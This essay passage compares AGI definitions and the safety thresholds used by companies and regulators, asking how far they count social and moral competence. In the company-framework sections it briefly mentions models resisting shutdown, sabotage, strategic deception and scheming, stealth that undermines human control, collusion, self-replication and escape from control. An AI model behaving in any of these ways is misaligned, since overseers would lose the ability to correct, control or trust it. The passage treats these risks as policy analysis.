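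Deception belongs on a list of abilities because a system that can mislead people can do something that other systems cannot. But including it shows how far this concept of intelligence is from some others. The philosopher Kwame Gyekye argued that the Akan would not call a clever manipulator wise, while in this framework skilful manipulation would count in a system's favour. Testers would also have to distinguish a system that cannot deceive from one that refuses to. They could use a bluffing game, in which all the players have agreed to be misled.

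Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of people, and calculating what percentage of the people each system outperforms on each faculty. If a system beat 700 out of 1,000 people at social cognition, it would be at the 70th percentile for that faculty. They do not combine the faculties into a single score, so good reasoning cannot make up for poor social cognition. A system below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks.

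Social cognition was one of the faculties that researchers were least able to test. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition. Until such tests exist, a company that adopts the framework may still measure mostly reasoning and knowledge.

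Social skills are also hard to test because they involve other people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most AI tests involve one system working alone. In a test of cooperation, the same system may get better results with a patient partner than with an irritable one.

### The human sample

Burnell and colleagues propose a comparison group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The group should otherwise be demographically representative. The researchers chose this education level because real-world tasks involve knowledge and abilities that people typically improve through formal education.

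That is a lower and more realistic standard than mastery of ten domains, and it comes with a plan to test people. But it excludes the Chewa adults without formal schooling whom Serpell asked about local children. They might do badly on written reasoning problems and very well at judging whom to trust, so excluding them could raise the human standard for the first and lower it for the second.

The framework also doesn't specify the population the sample should represent. This may make little difference for a test of visual perception, but it matters much more for a test of social norms. For example, a test question might be what a young person should do when an older relative gives a visitor wrong directions in front of the family. In one place the best answer may be to correct the mistake at once, and in another to wait until the relative has left the room. A worldwide sample would show how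 much people disagree, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to mark correct.

### Next to what ordinary people include

The table compares both frameworks with what people in different societies told researchers about intelligence.

| What people include | Where | Hendrycks definition (2025) | DeepMind framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and solving problems | Most groups | Reasoning and mathematics, 20% | Reasoning, problem solving |
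| Practical skills, such as making a fire | Togo, Côte d'Ivoire | Physical skills left out | Control of a body, under generation |
| Understanding others | Luo, Japan | Theory of mind, 2%, and parts of other items | Social perception, theory of mind |
| Working with others | Chewa, Taiwan | No separate item | Cooperation, negotiation |
| Admitting mistakes | United States | Not making things up, 4% | Noticing and correcting errors |
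| Obeying, sharing and being trustworthy | Luo, Chewa | No item | Left to tests of propensities |

Critics who say that definitions of AGI ignore the social side of intelligence are therefore only partly right. The first framework covers little social skill, while the second covers it well. The first omits social responsibility, which includes much of what the Luo call *luoro*, and the second leaves it to another kind of test.

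A few abilities come close to it. Burnell and colleagues include noticing one's own errors, which is necessary for admitting them, but someone can notice a mistake and hide it. They also include the ability to act according to social norms, but a con artist has that ability too and uses it to deceive people. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system remembers a user's preferences and applies them without a reminder. This resembles the Baoulé child who does chores without being asked, but the test measures memory, while the Baoulé were praising willingness.

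Neither list includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. Burnell and colleagues count setting goals and sticking to them as an executive function, but a person can set a bad goal and stick to it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that a different concept of intelligence could include the ability to question the goals one is given. This ability would be part of moral competence, but it would not be the obedience that many of the parents in Africa wanted from their children.

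Burnell and colleagues recognize that responsibility matters. They write that a system's propensities, including its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, will significantly affect its safety and reliability. They call for robust tests of these tendencies but leave a full account of them to other research. Reporting ability and conduct separately is a sensible practice, but the framework provides ten faculties, a human comparison group and a scoring method for ability, and only a short list of questions for conduct.

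The framework includes the ability to remember to do something at the right moment, with the example of remembering to buy milk at the shop. A Chewa parent might send a child on a similar errand. Under the framework, a test of this ability would cover whether the child remembered the milk, and a separate study would cover whether the child brought back the change.

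## What would a definition that counted social and moral competence look like?

Several groups have proposed assessing AI systems on how they treat people as well as on what they can do. Some proposals could serve as definitions of AGI, while others are tests or principles that a definition could draw on. It is unclear whether anyone can score good conduct, and whose idea of good conduct the score would reflect.

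### A cup on the edge of a table

The Tong Test, from Beijing, is named after the Chinese character for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI system a body in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it would handle objects and deal with other agents, some controlled by people. They imagine a household assistant that comes across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee, with no instructions about either. If a small child asks it for sharp scissors to play with, it should not simply obey.

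The system gets six marks, each on a scale of five levels. Five of the marks are for abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. The sixth is for values, and its levels run from survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of the group. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values, and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. The system's mark on each scale is the highest level of task it can complete.

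To test values, Peng and colleagues would give the system no goal. In one scenario, a cup stands close to the edge of a table, and the testers watch whether the system moves it somewhere safer. This tests willingness to help without being asked, which the Baoulé praised in children. The Hendrycks and Google DeepMind frameworks don't score it.

But a system might also move the cup for the sake of tidiness, which Peng and colleagues mention as something an agent could value. Testers would need to compare dangerous cups with merely untidy ones. The scoring rule, which records the highest level a system reaches, is a bigger problem. It makes sense for vision, but values concern how a system tends to act, and nobody would call a system careful if it moved the cup in three rooms out of a hundred.

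Peng and colleagues include values because they think a general system needs them. They argue that if being able to do a hundred tasks doesn't make a system general, adding one more doesn't either. People can take on endless tasks that nobody defined in advance, and a system that did the same would have to set its own tasks, which requires it to value something. This argument shows that a general agent needs some values, but not that those values must be good. A thief who notices a hundred-dollar bill and pockets it has also set his own task. Peng and colleagues justify human values in particular by appealing to trust and safety, and they also want independent systems to constrain what the agent does.

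According to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the Tong test puts TongTong, a simulated little girl, at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, advises against reading too much into such results. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he calls standardised tests useful tools but not definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature.

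### The OECD's scale for social interaction

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including one for social interaction. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* presents reaching level 5 on all nine as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. An AI that scored below 5 on social interaction would not meet that benchmark, however good it was at mathematics.

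| Level | Examples of what a system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect that someone is there and give scripted responses |
| 2 | Recognise individuals, detect emotion from tone, recall past events |
| 3 | Read body language, take turns with others at a road junction |
| 4 | Attract a waiter's attention, judge when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Learn new social norms, describe a scene from another person's perspective |

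The scale combines seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting: whether the system has a body, remembers earlier encounters and has a distinct identity. The others are communication, emotional skills, social perception and solving social problems. In November 2024, the OECD's experts put both GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o had a good memory but no body and little social perception, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems. The single number does not show these differences. Because the scale also counts having a body, a text-only counsellor could not reach level 5, however well it understood people.

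These ratings describe systems that are now two years old, and the OECD planned to begin updating them in 2026. Few tests cover the full complexity of social interaction, so the ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. That is reasonable as a stopgap, but the OECD warns that people tend to think AI systems are socially responsive when they are not, and experts may make the same mistake.

Ethics appears on other scales. At level 3 in problem solving, a system can reason about an ethical problem that someone describes to it. At level 5, it can also resolve conflicts and detect bullying. A level 5 robot refuses tasks that conflict with "legal or moral guidelines", a requirement that concerns conduct as well as ability. The scale does not specify whose guidelines these are.

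Including social ability has already affected one practical assessment. OECD (2026) compared the nine scales with the requirements of different occupations to estimate AI's potential effects on work over the next five to ten years. AI was closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of jobs that need interpersonal understanding, judgement and responsibility. A framework limited to reasoning and knowledge would have missed part of that difference. However, the estimate depends on the accuracy of the underlying ratings.

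### Wise machines

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI has become smart without becoming wise. The group includes Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who studies wisdom, and Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to the Hendrycks definition. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, such as those where the values at stake can't be measured on one scale or where nobody can list every possible outcome.

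People often handle such problems with rules of thumb, which can conflict. For example, a leading cardiologist could trust her own judgement or that of a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. A wise person looks for missing information, chooses between conflicting rules and checks that the result makes sense. This requires metacognition, which includes recognising what one doesn't know, seeking other people's perspectives and balancing their interests.

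Johnson and colleagues would base a test on tasks that psychologists already use with people. The test-taker reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what to do next, and raters score the reflection against criteria set in advance. If the dilemma were about two siblings quarrelling over money, an answer might earn marks for considering both sides and admitting uncertainty, whichever sibling it favoured. AI systems would get new, detailed dilemmas, including some that an AI system itself might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

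People who disagree about the right answer could therefore still agree on the score. This matters to Johnson and colleagues because they see no good way to choose whose values an AI system should have, and they worry that building in today's values would hold back moral progress. They would rather give the system good strategies for reasoning. Rudnev and colleagues' international study of wisdom offers some support, since people in all eight cultural regions judged others along the same two dimensions.

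Strategies for handling conflicting norms are not neutral either. Johnson and colleagues suggest, for example, a bias towards inaction, in which a system holds back if an action risks harm according to any one of the norms. But a robot that ignores a crying baby because some parents think comforting it does harm is following those parents' norm over that of parents who would comfort the baby.

Good strategies can also serve bad ends. Another of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom is a political consultant who imagines the client losing an election in order to prevent it. The same strategy would work equally well for a corrupt client. In the version published in 2026, they acknowledge that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom and that most psychological models also include concern for others. They suggest that even selfish people may do best by caring about the common good, because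 they meet the same partners again or need a good reputation. But neither reason applies to a swindler whom nobody else knows and who never sees the victim again.

A written reflection also shows how a system reasons when asked to, which may differ from how it behaves. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace real-world experience, and want society to introduce increasingly autonomous systems slowly.

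### Knowing the local rules

Two proposals from 2026 concern whether AI systems can deal with people from different cultures. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into three parts. A system first has to notice when culture matters, as it does for whether to tip a driver in Japan but not for the boiling point of water. The system then has to work out which culture is relevant. Someone who writes "flat" instead of "apartment" may be British even if their internet address is American. If there are no clues, the system should acknowledge the ambiguity and not assume a Western answer.

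The last part is fluency, which means knowing the facts, reflecting the variety within a culture, and adapting content and tone to local norms. Testers can score factual knowledge with an answer key, but they would probably need community members to judge the tone.

In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) say that researchers use "cultural awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably. They define each term separately, using the example of a Japanese user who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A system with awareness knows that Japanese workplaces value formality. A system with sensitivity doesn't assume this holds for every workplace, since customs vary by region, generation and organisation. A system with competence also adapts as the user explains more. Most existing tests cover only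 awareness, so a high score on one of these is weak evidence of how a system would handle the conversation.

The theories of human communication behind this scheme also include attitudes such as respect and openness. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave these out because they do not assume that AI systems have anything comparable, and they assess only observable behaviour. That caution is sensible, but it means they measure social skill and not social responsibility.

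### Intelligence as a relationship

All these tests treat intelligence as something an individual system has. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi questions that assumption in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), arguing that Western thought made rationality the mark of a person and that AI inherited this idea. The southern African ethic of ubuntu holds instead that a person becomes a person through other people. Mhlambi uses ubuntu mainly to judge how people build and govern AI, including whether they exclude the communities it affects, and does not propose a test of intelligence.

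Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme headed by Jason Edward Lewis in Canada and Hēmi Whaanga in New Zealand, also starts from relationships. Its researchers want to base AI design on Indigenous knowledge systems, which they think offer a richer idea of intelligence than the one most current AI is built on. Because they work from the knowledge of particular communities, a single worldwide scale would defeat much of their purpose.

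A researcher could still measure parts of a relational account. If two neighbours used an AI system to settle a quarrel, the researcher could check a month later whether they were still on speaking terms. The result would depend on the neighbours as well as the system. A relational thinker would consider this realistic, while a test designer would consider it noise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a similar account, in which agents perform intelligence together in a particular setting. They concede that intelligence defined this way may be harder to measure and to compare across systems.

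### Letting more people decide

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to change who writes definitions rather than offer one of their own. They object that the people who write them now mostly have power over AI's future, while those more likely to suffer its harms have little say. They think that if AGI will affect almost everyone, as its advocates expect, the people affected should help decide which forms of machine intelligence are worth building, or whether to build them at all.

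Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think it is enough for experts to be open about their choices. They compare this with the UN's climate panel, where 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed countries. Telling everyone else which value judgements went into the emission figures doesn't help much if they lack the expertise to work out alternatives. The paper's suggestion is to rely on elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than hold a referendum on every question. They still see expert knowledge as indispensable.

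This is a procedure for choosing a standard, so no system can be scored against it until someone has carried it out. Assemblies in Nairobi and Oslo might choose different tests, and the same system could then count as AGI in one city but not the other. That would be tolerable if each city were deciding which systems to use in its schools, but a serious problem for an international treaty that applied only to AGI.

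Inviting a community to take part doesn't guarantee that everyone in it has a voice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on groups that manage community forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one participant per household, custom favoured men as representatives, and meetings clashed with women's household work.

### Whose answer is correct?

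The proposals differ in what testers would score and in who would set the standard.

| Proposal | What testers would score | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Five abilities, and values shown in unprompted acts | Researchers |
| OECD | Social interaction, with ethics on other scales | A panel of experts |
| Johnson and colleagues | Reflections on dilemmas | Researchers, who choose the criteria |
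| Dev and colleagues | Noticing, identifying and adapting to a culture | Local knowledge and norms, as researchers record them |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues | Knowledge, framing and adaptation in conversation | Researchers, drawing on theories of communication |
| Mhlambi, Abundant Intelligences | No score | The communities concerned |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Whatever the participants choose | The people affected, with expert help |

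An invented example shows how much can depend on the last column. Suppose a test question is whether a young employee should correct a manager's mistake during a meeting or wait until afterwards. In country A, 80% of people say to correct it during the meeting, and in country B, 30% do. If each country counts equally, the average is 55%, and speaking up is marked correct. If each person counts equally and B has three times A's population, the average is (80 + 3 × 30) / 4, or 42.5%, and waiting is marked correct. A system that gives the same answer in both cases would be scored differently, even though people's opinions are the same.

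Publishing separate results for A and B avoids the averaging, and the cultural frameworks give some support for doing so. But following a local norm is not always good conduct. Suppose a forestry group that allows one participant per household asks an AI system to write its invitations. A culturally fluent system might address them to the men, while a morally competent one might point out that this would leave out the women who use the forest. A test that rewards only conformity would give the second system a lower score for raising the problem.

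An author does not speak for a society, so collecting definitions from authors in different countries would not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues base the Tong Test's value levels on psychological theories such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which is American. They also match three of the test's features to Sternberg's theory that intelligence has practical, creative and analytical parts. The ICLR abstract includes a plan to discuss "Eastern philosophical thinking", but treating the test as the Chinese concept of intelligence would still be a mistake. Similarly, ubuntu is a southern African ethic and does not show what Luo or Baoulé villagers think. Mhlambi and the Beijing researchers can add ideas that others have overlooked, but finding out how many people share those ideas requires surveys.

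### One question or two

A definition of AGI that claims to cover the breadth of human ability is incomplete without moral competence. Recognising that a small child shouldn't play with sharp scissors is an ability, and nearly every adult has it. Testers can assess moral competence without settling every moral dispute, just as they can test someone's English without settling every dispute about grammar.

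The OECD's benchmark combines two separate things, what a system recognises and whether it acts on it. A robot that met every other requirement but carried out immoral orders would fall short of level 5 and so would not count as human-level general intelligence. The Tong Test keeps ability and conduct apart by giving six separate marks, provided that nobody requires a minimum mark for values before calling a system AGI.

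A supporter of ubuntu might reject this separation, because on a relational view ability has no meaning apart from how it affects other people. That is a coherent position about what counts as intelligence, but someone who holds it would still want to know whether a machine handed over the scissors because it didn't understand the danger or because it didn't care. Better training in recognising danger might help only if the problem was a lack of understanding.

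Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the ability to question goals could be part of intelligence. This is a harder case, because a system that can question goals could refuse harmful orders, but also harmless ones or an instruction to shut down. Testers could score how well a system reasons about goals without deciding how much freedom it should have to act on its conclusions.

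## Which abilities do company and government thresholds measure?

A company can decide that a model needs stronger safeguards without deciding whether it is AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its Astra model, but its safety framework attached no requirement to that statement. That month, OpenAI also announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards under OpenAI's rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

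Most company thresholds are based on lists of abilities that could lead to serious harm. European and Californian laws also use computing power as a stand-in for general ability to determine which models to regulate. Human-level intelligence is used as a threshold mainly in American bills about superintelligence, none of which is law.

### What the companies track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but it was still applying the framework to Astra two weeks later.

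| Company | Ability it tracks | Harm that justifies tracking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic attacks by individuals or small groups |
| Anthropic | Replacing the few specialists who could design new weapons of this kind | An event as bad as COVID-19, or worse |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by a system that people rely on heavily | Permanently higher odds of a global catastrophe |
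| Anthropic | Automating the work of top research teams | Threats to international security, sudden shifts of power |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical assistance | More frequent attacks, or a new agent that could kill millions |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Attacks on a larger scale, including on military and industrial systems |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | New dangers arriving faster than people can oversee them |
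| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assistance | Attacks that cause severe harm |
| Google | Help with cyberattacks | High-impact attacks that cause severe harm |
| Google | Harmful manipulation | Large-scale harm from changed beliefs and behaviour |
| Google | Speeding up or automating AI research | A society less able to manage the risks of AI |
| Google | Stealth and awareness of its own situation | A model that undermines human control |

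Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. None of these companies starts from a definition of human intelligence. A system without theory of mind, which could not count as AGI under the Hendrycks definition, could still cross the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

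Each threshold also applies separately, so nobody has to decide how to weight chemistry against hacking. Crossing one is enough to require a response, even if the model is bad at everything else.

The companies also confine these lists to very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm from a chatbot giving one lonely user terrible advice would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with such cases under other rules. Anthropic likewise leaves harms short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Leaving an ability off the list therefore doesn't mean the company ignores it.

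Crossing a threshold has different effects at each company. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its "High" level, and during development for a model at its "Critical" level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has instead separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

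### Replacing the researchers

The thresholds for AI research come closest to a concept of general intelligence, because research requires many abilities at once. They also use the companies' own staff as a human baseline. Google would apply its highest security level to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A model would reach OpenAI's High level if it had the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

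A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress becomes twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a 9-fold (3 × 3) increase in computing power. At double the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

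AI researchers have a reason to test whether AI can do AI research, since automating it could make every other danger arrive sooner. A critic could still say that they have made their own work the test of whether an AI is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold also covers research in energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research. It explains that current systems are probably strongest there and that the field is easier to assess. Boring's narrow working definition of intelligence, "what the tests test", applies here in part, because ease of measurement has narrowed what Anthropic looks for within its own threshold.

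These thresholds implicitly require some social skill. A system that fully replaced a research team would have to divide up the work and handle disagreements, at least among copies of itself, but it would not need social skills such as being considerate to a grandmother.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once explicitly tracked a social ability, persuasion. It was one of four categories in the first version of the company's framework, from December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the model "medium" or lower in every category with safeguards in place. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion.

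In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. Under the new rules, it tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm
- measurable: tests can follow the ability closely
- severe: the harm reaches the company's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: the outcome was not possible with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker
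- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions across society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

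Suppose a party uses a model to send ten million voters personal messages and wins an election it would otherwise have lost. Campaign staff could have written such messages in 2021, but not as many for as little money, so the case might count as net new. It would be harder to fit to the other criteria, because the damage is hard to measure in casualties or dollars, it builds up over years, and voters may be able to reverse it at the next election.

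A model that deceives a head of government into starting a war would fit the criteria better, and OpenAI's framework does not explain why such a case would fall short. The criteria are sensible for deciding where to prepare in advance, but sudden, countable harms meet them more easily. Influence over people often works slowly and through other people's choices, so it is less likely to meet them, whether or not anyone regards it as part of intelligence.

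OpenAI's framework still covers a little social skill through a second list, its "research categories", which the company studies but doesn't yet treat as tracked risks. One of these categories, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction, includes tricking people into giving up access or information.

Legal requirements then led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it complies with European and Californian law, while keeping the older framework as its main approach to the most serious risks. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets out three levels, with examples, for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory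 and thinks that watching for misuse after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

That may well be right for influence campaigns, which depend on who is using the model and how many accounts they have. But monitoring begins only once the model is in use. Under the 2023 rules, a high enough persuasion score could have stopped a release.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

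In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Under the current definition, a model reaches this level if its manipulative abilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and so increase expected harm on a severe scale.

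Google marks the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy (how well a model changes people's minds) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative methods). Few other entries on these lists so clearly pair a social ability with the tendency to use it.

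Google and OpenAI agree about much of the problem. Google notes that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other risks and that society can defend itself. It uses these points to argue against very costly security for models at this level, whereas OpenAI has a rule excluding risks that are neither immediate nor irremediable. The companies therefore disagree about what belongs in a safety framework, and neither argues that persuasion is or isn't a form of intelligence.

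Google DeepMind's researchers count manipulation among the social skills in the framework by Burnell and colleagues. An AI system that was better at manipulation would score higher on social skills and also move closer to the company's safety threshold.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes the addition of lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This reliance matters more for manipulation than for hacking, because independent testers can check whether a program breaks into a computer but could disagree about when advice, advertising or argument has become manipulation.

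### Conduct as evidence of safety

The companies mostly use a model's abilities to decide when to worry and its conduct to decide whether it is safe to continue. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion and no separate one for cyberattacks. But Anthropic recommends that once a system could commit serious sabotage, the developer argue convincingly that it won't. The developer could support that argument with evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

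Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Two copies of the same model could fall on different sides of it if one wrote poems and the other helped to train its successor. Chewa adults chose a trustworthy child before sending anyone on an errand, whereas Anthropic's threshold applies when people have already given a model important work, or are about to, and need to know whether they can trust it.

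OpenAI lists several claims that a developer could make about a model that might act harmfully by itself:

- it can't carry out the harmful task without help
- it consistently applies human values in new situations, without instructions, to avoid causing harm
- it consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, that rule the harm out
- people and other AI systems would detect and stop it
- it lacks the access it would need

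The claim about human values comes close to moral competence, and the claim about instructions is closer to the obedience that many parents in the African studies wanted. OpenAI doesn't specify whose values it means. Good values are one way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI doesn't require every claim on the list, so a model without any moral competence could pass if it had no means of doing damage. That is reasonable for containing a particular danger.

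The two kinds of evidence can connect, as when concern that Astra might break into computers led OpenAI to examine more closely what the model tended to do. After finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it had put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold while it gathered that evidence. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

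OpenAI tracks some model behaviour without setting a threshold for it. In September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing behaviour that departs from what OpenAI intended, together with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Google has a threshold for stealth, but it can accept a model above that level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

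### A list from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published their own framework in 2025. For an assessment based on it, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's researchers considered where someone would use a model, where the threat would come from and which abilities would make it possible. They arrived at seven areas:

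- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. The researchers judged that most of the models they tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but that none had crossed a red line. They also follow what they call the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance in step with ability, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

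Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept persuasion when they reduced the assessment to five areas in February. The Shanghai list is therefore broader on social abilities than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and the American companies don't track collusion separately. But Google also has a threshold for manipulation, so the differences aren't simply between China and the West.

Like their American counterparts, the researchers in Shanghai based their list on threats, not on what people in China consider intelligent. One laboratory and one partner organisation also couldn't represent the views of the country's 1.4 billion people. The comparison suggests that specialists who worry about the same disasters will write similar lists, even in different societies.

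The Chinese government's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, address social influence more directly. A provider must undergo a security assessment if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules also require services to uphold "core socialist values", whereas the companies' frameworks don't specify whose values count. These requirements show what the state wants to control more than what Chinese people think intelligence is. Even a very simple chatbot could fall under the rules if enough people used it.

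### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act does contain a concept of general ability. It applies special rules to a "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legislators did not list the tasks or assign them weights, so social tasks count as much as any others. A model that wrote condolence letters, translated recipes and solved equations might qualify, but one that only transcribed speech would not, however well it did so.

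Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The test compares models with other AI systems, so the legislators did not have to choose a human baseline or argue about whether it should include people without formal schooling. The comparison also means that the standard rises as the best models improve.

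Because such a comparison is hard to make, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities above the threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb gives a model's total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13), just below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 1.8 × 10^25, so the presumption would apply.

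A regulator can check this figure before anyone has tested the model, and without agreement on what intelligence is. But developers keep learning to do more with less computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could match the larger model with 6 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the figure or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as the number of users. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

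The number of operations doesn't show what a model has learned. It reflects social skill only if that skill grows with computing power, and it doesn't measure conduct. The EU fills part of that gap with its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the code, manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Its list of propensities also covers conduct such as lawlessness.

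European law uses all three approaches. It classifies models as general-purpose by their generality, uses computing power as a stand-in for the most advanced abilities, and bases the assessment on a list of dangers. It gives social skill a firmer place than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks do, and the code gave OpenAI a reason to list manipulation again.

The similarities among these lists are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the lists were not developed independently. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria. If an early and influential list left out an important danger, later lists could easily repeat the omission, and their agreement would not show that experts had independently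 judged the danger to be minor.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are trained on a broad range of data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters would fall under the EU's stricter rules but not under California's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

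The law defines catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- conduct without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
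- escape from the control of the developer or user

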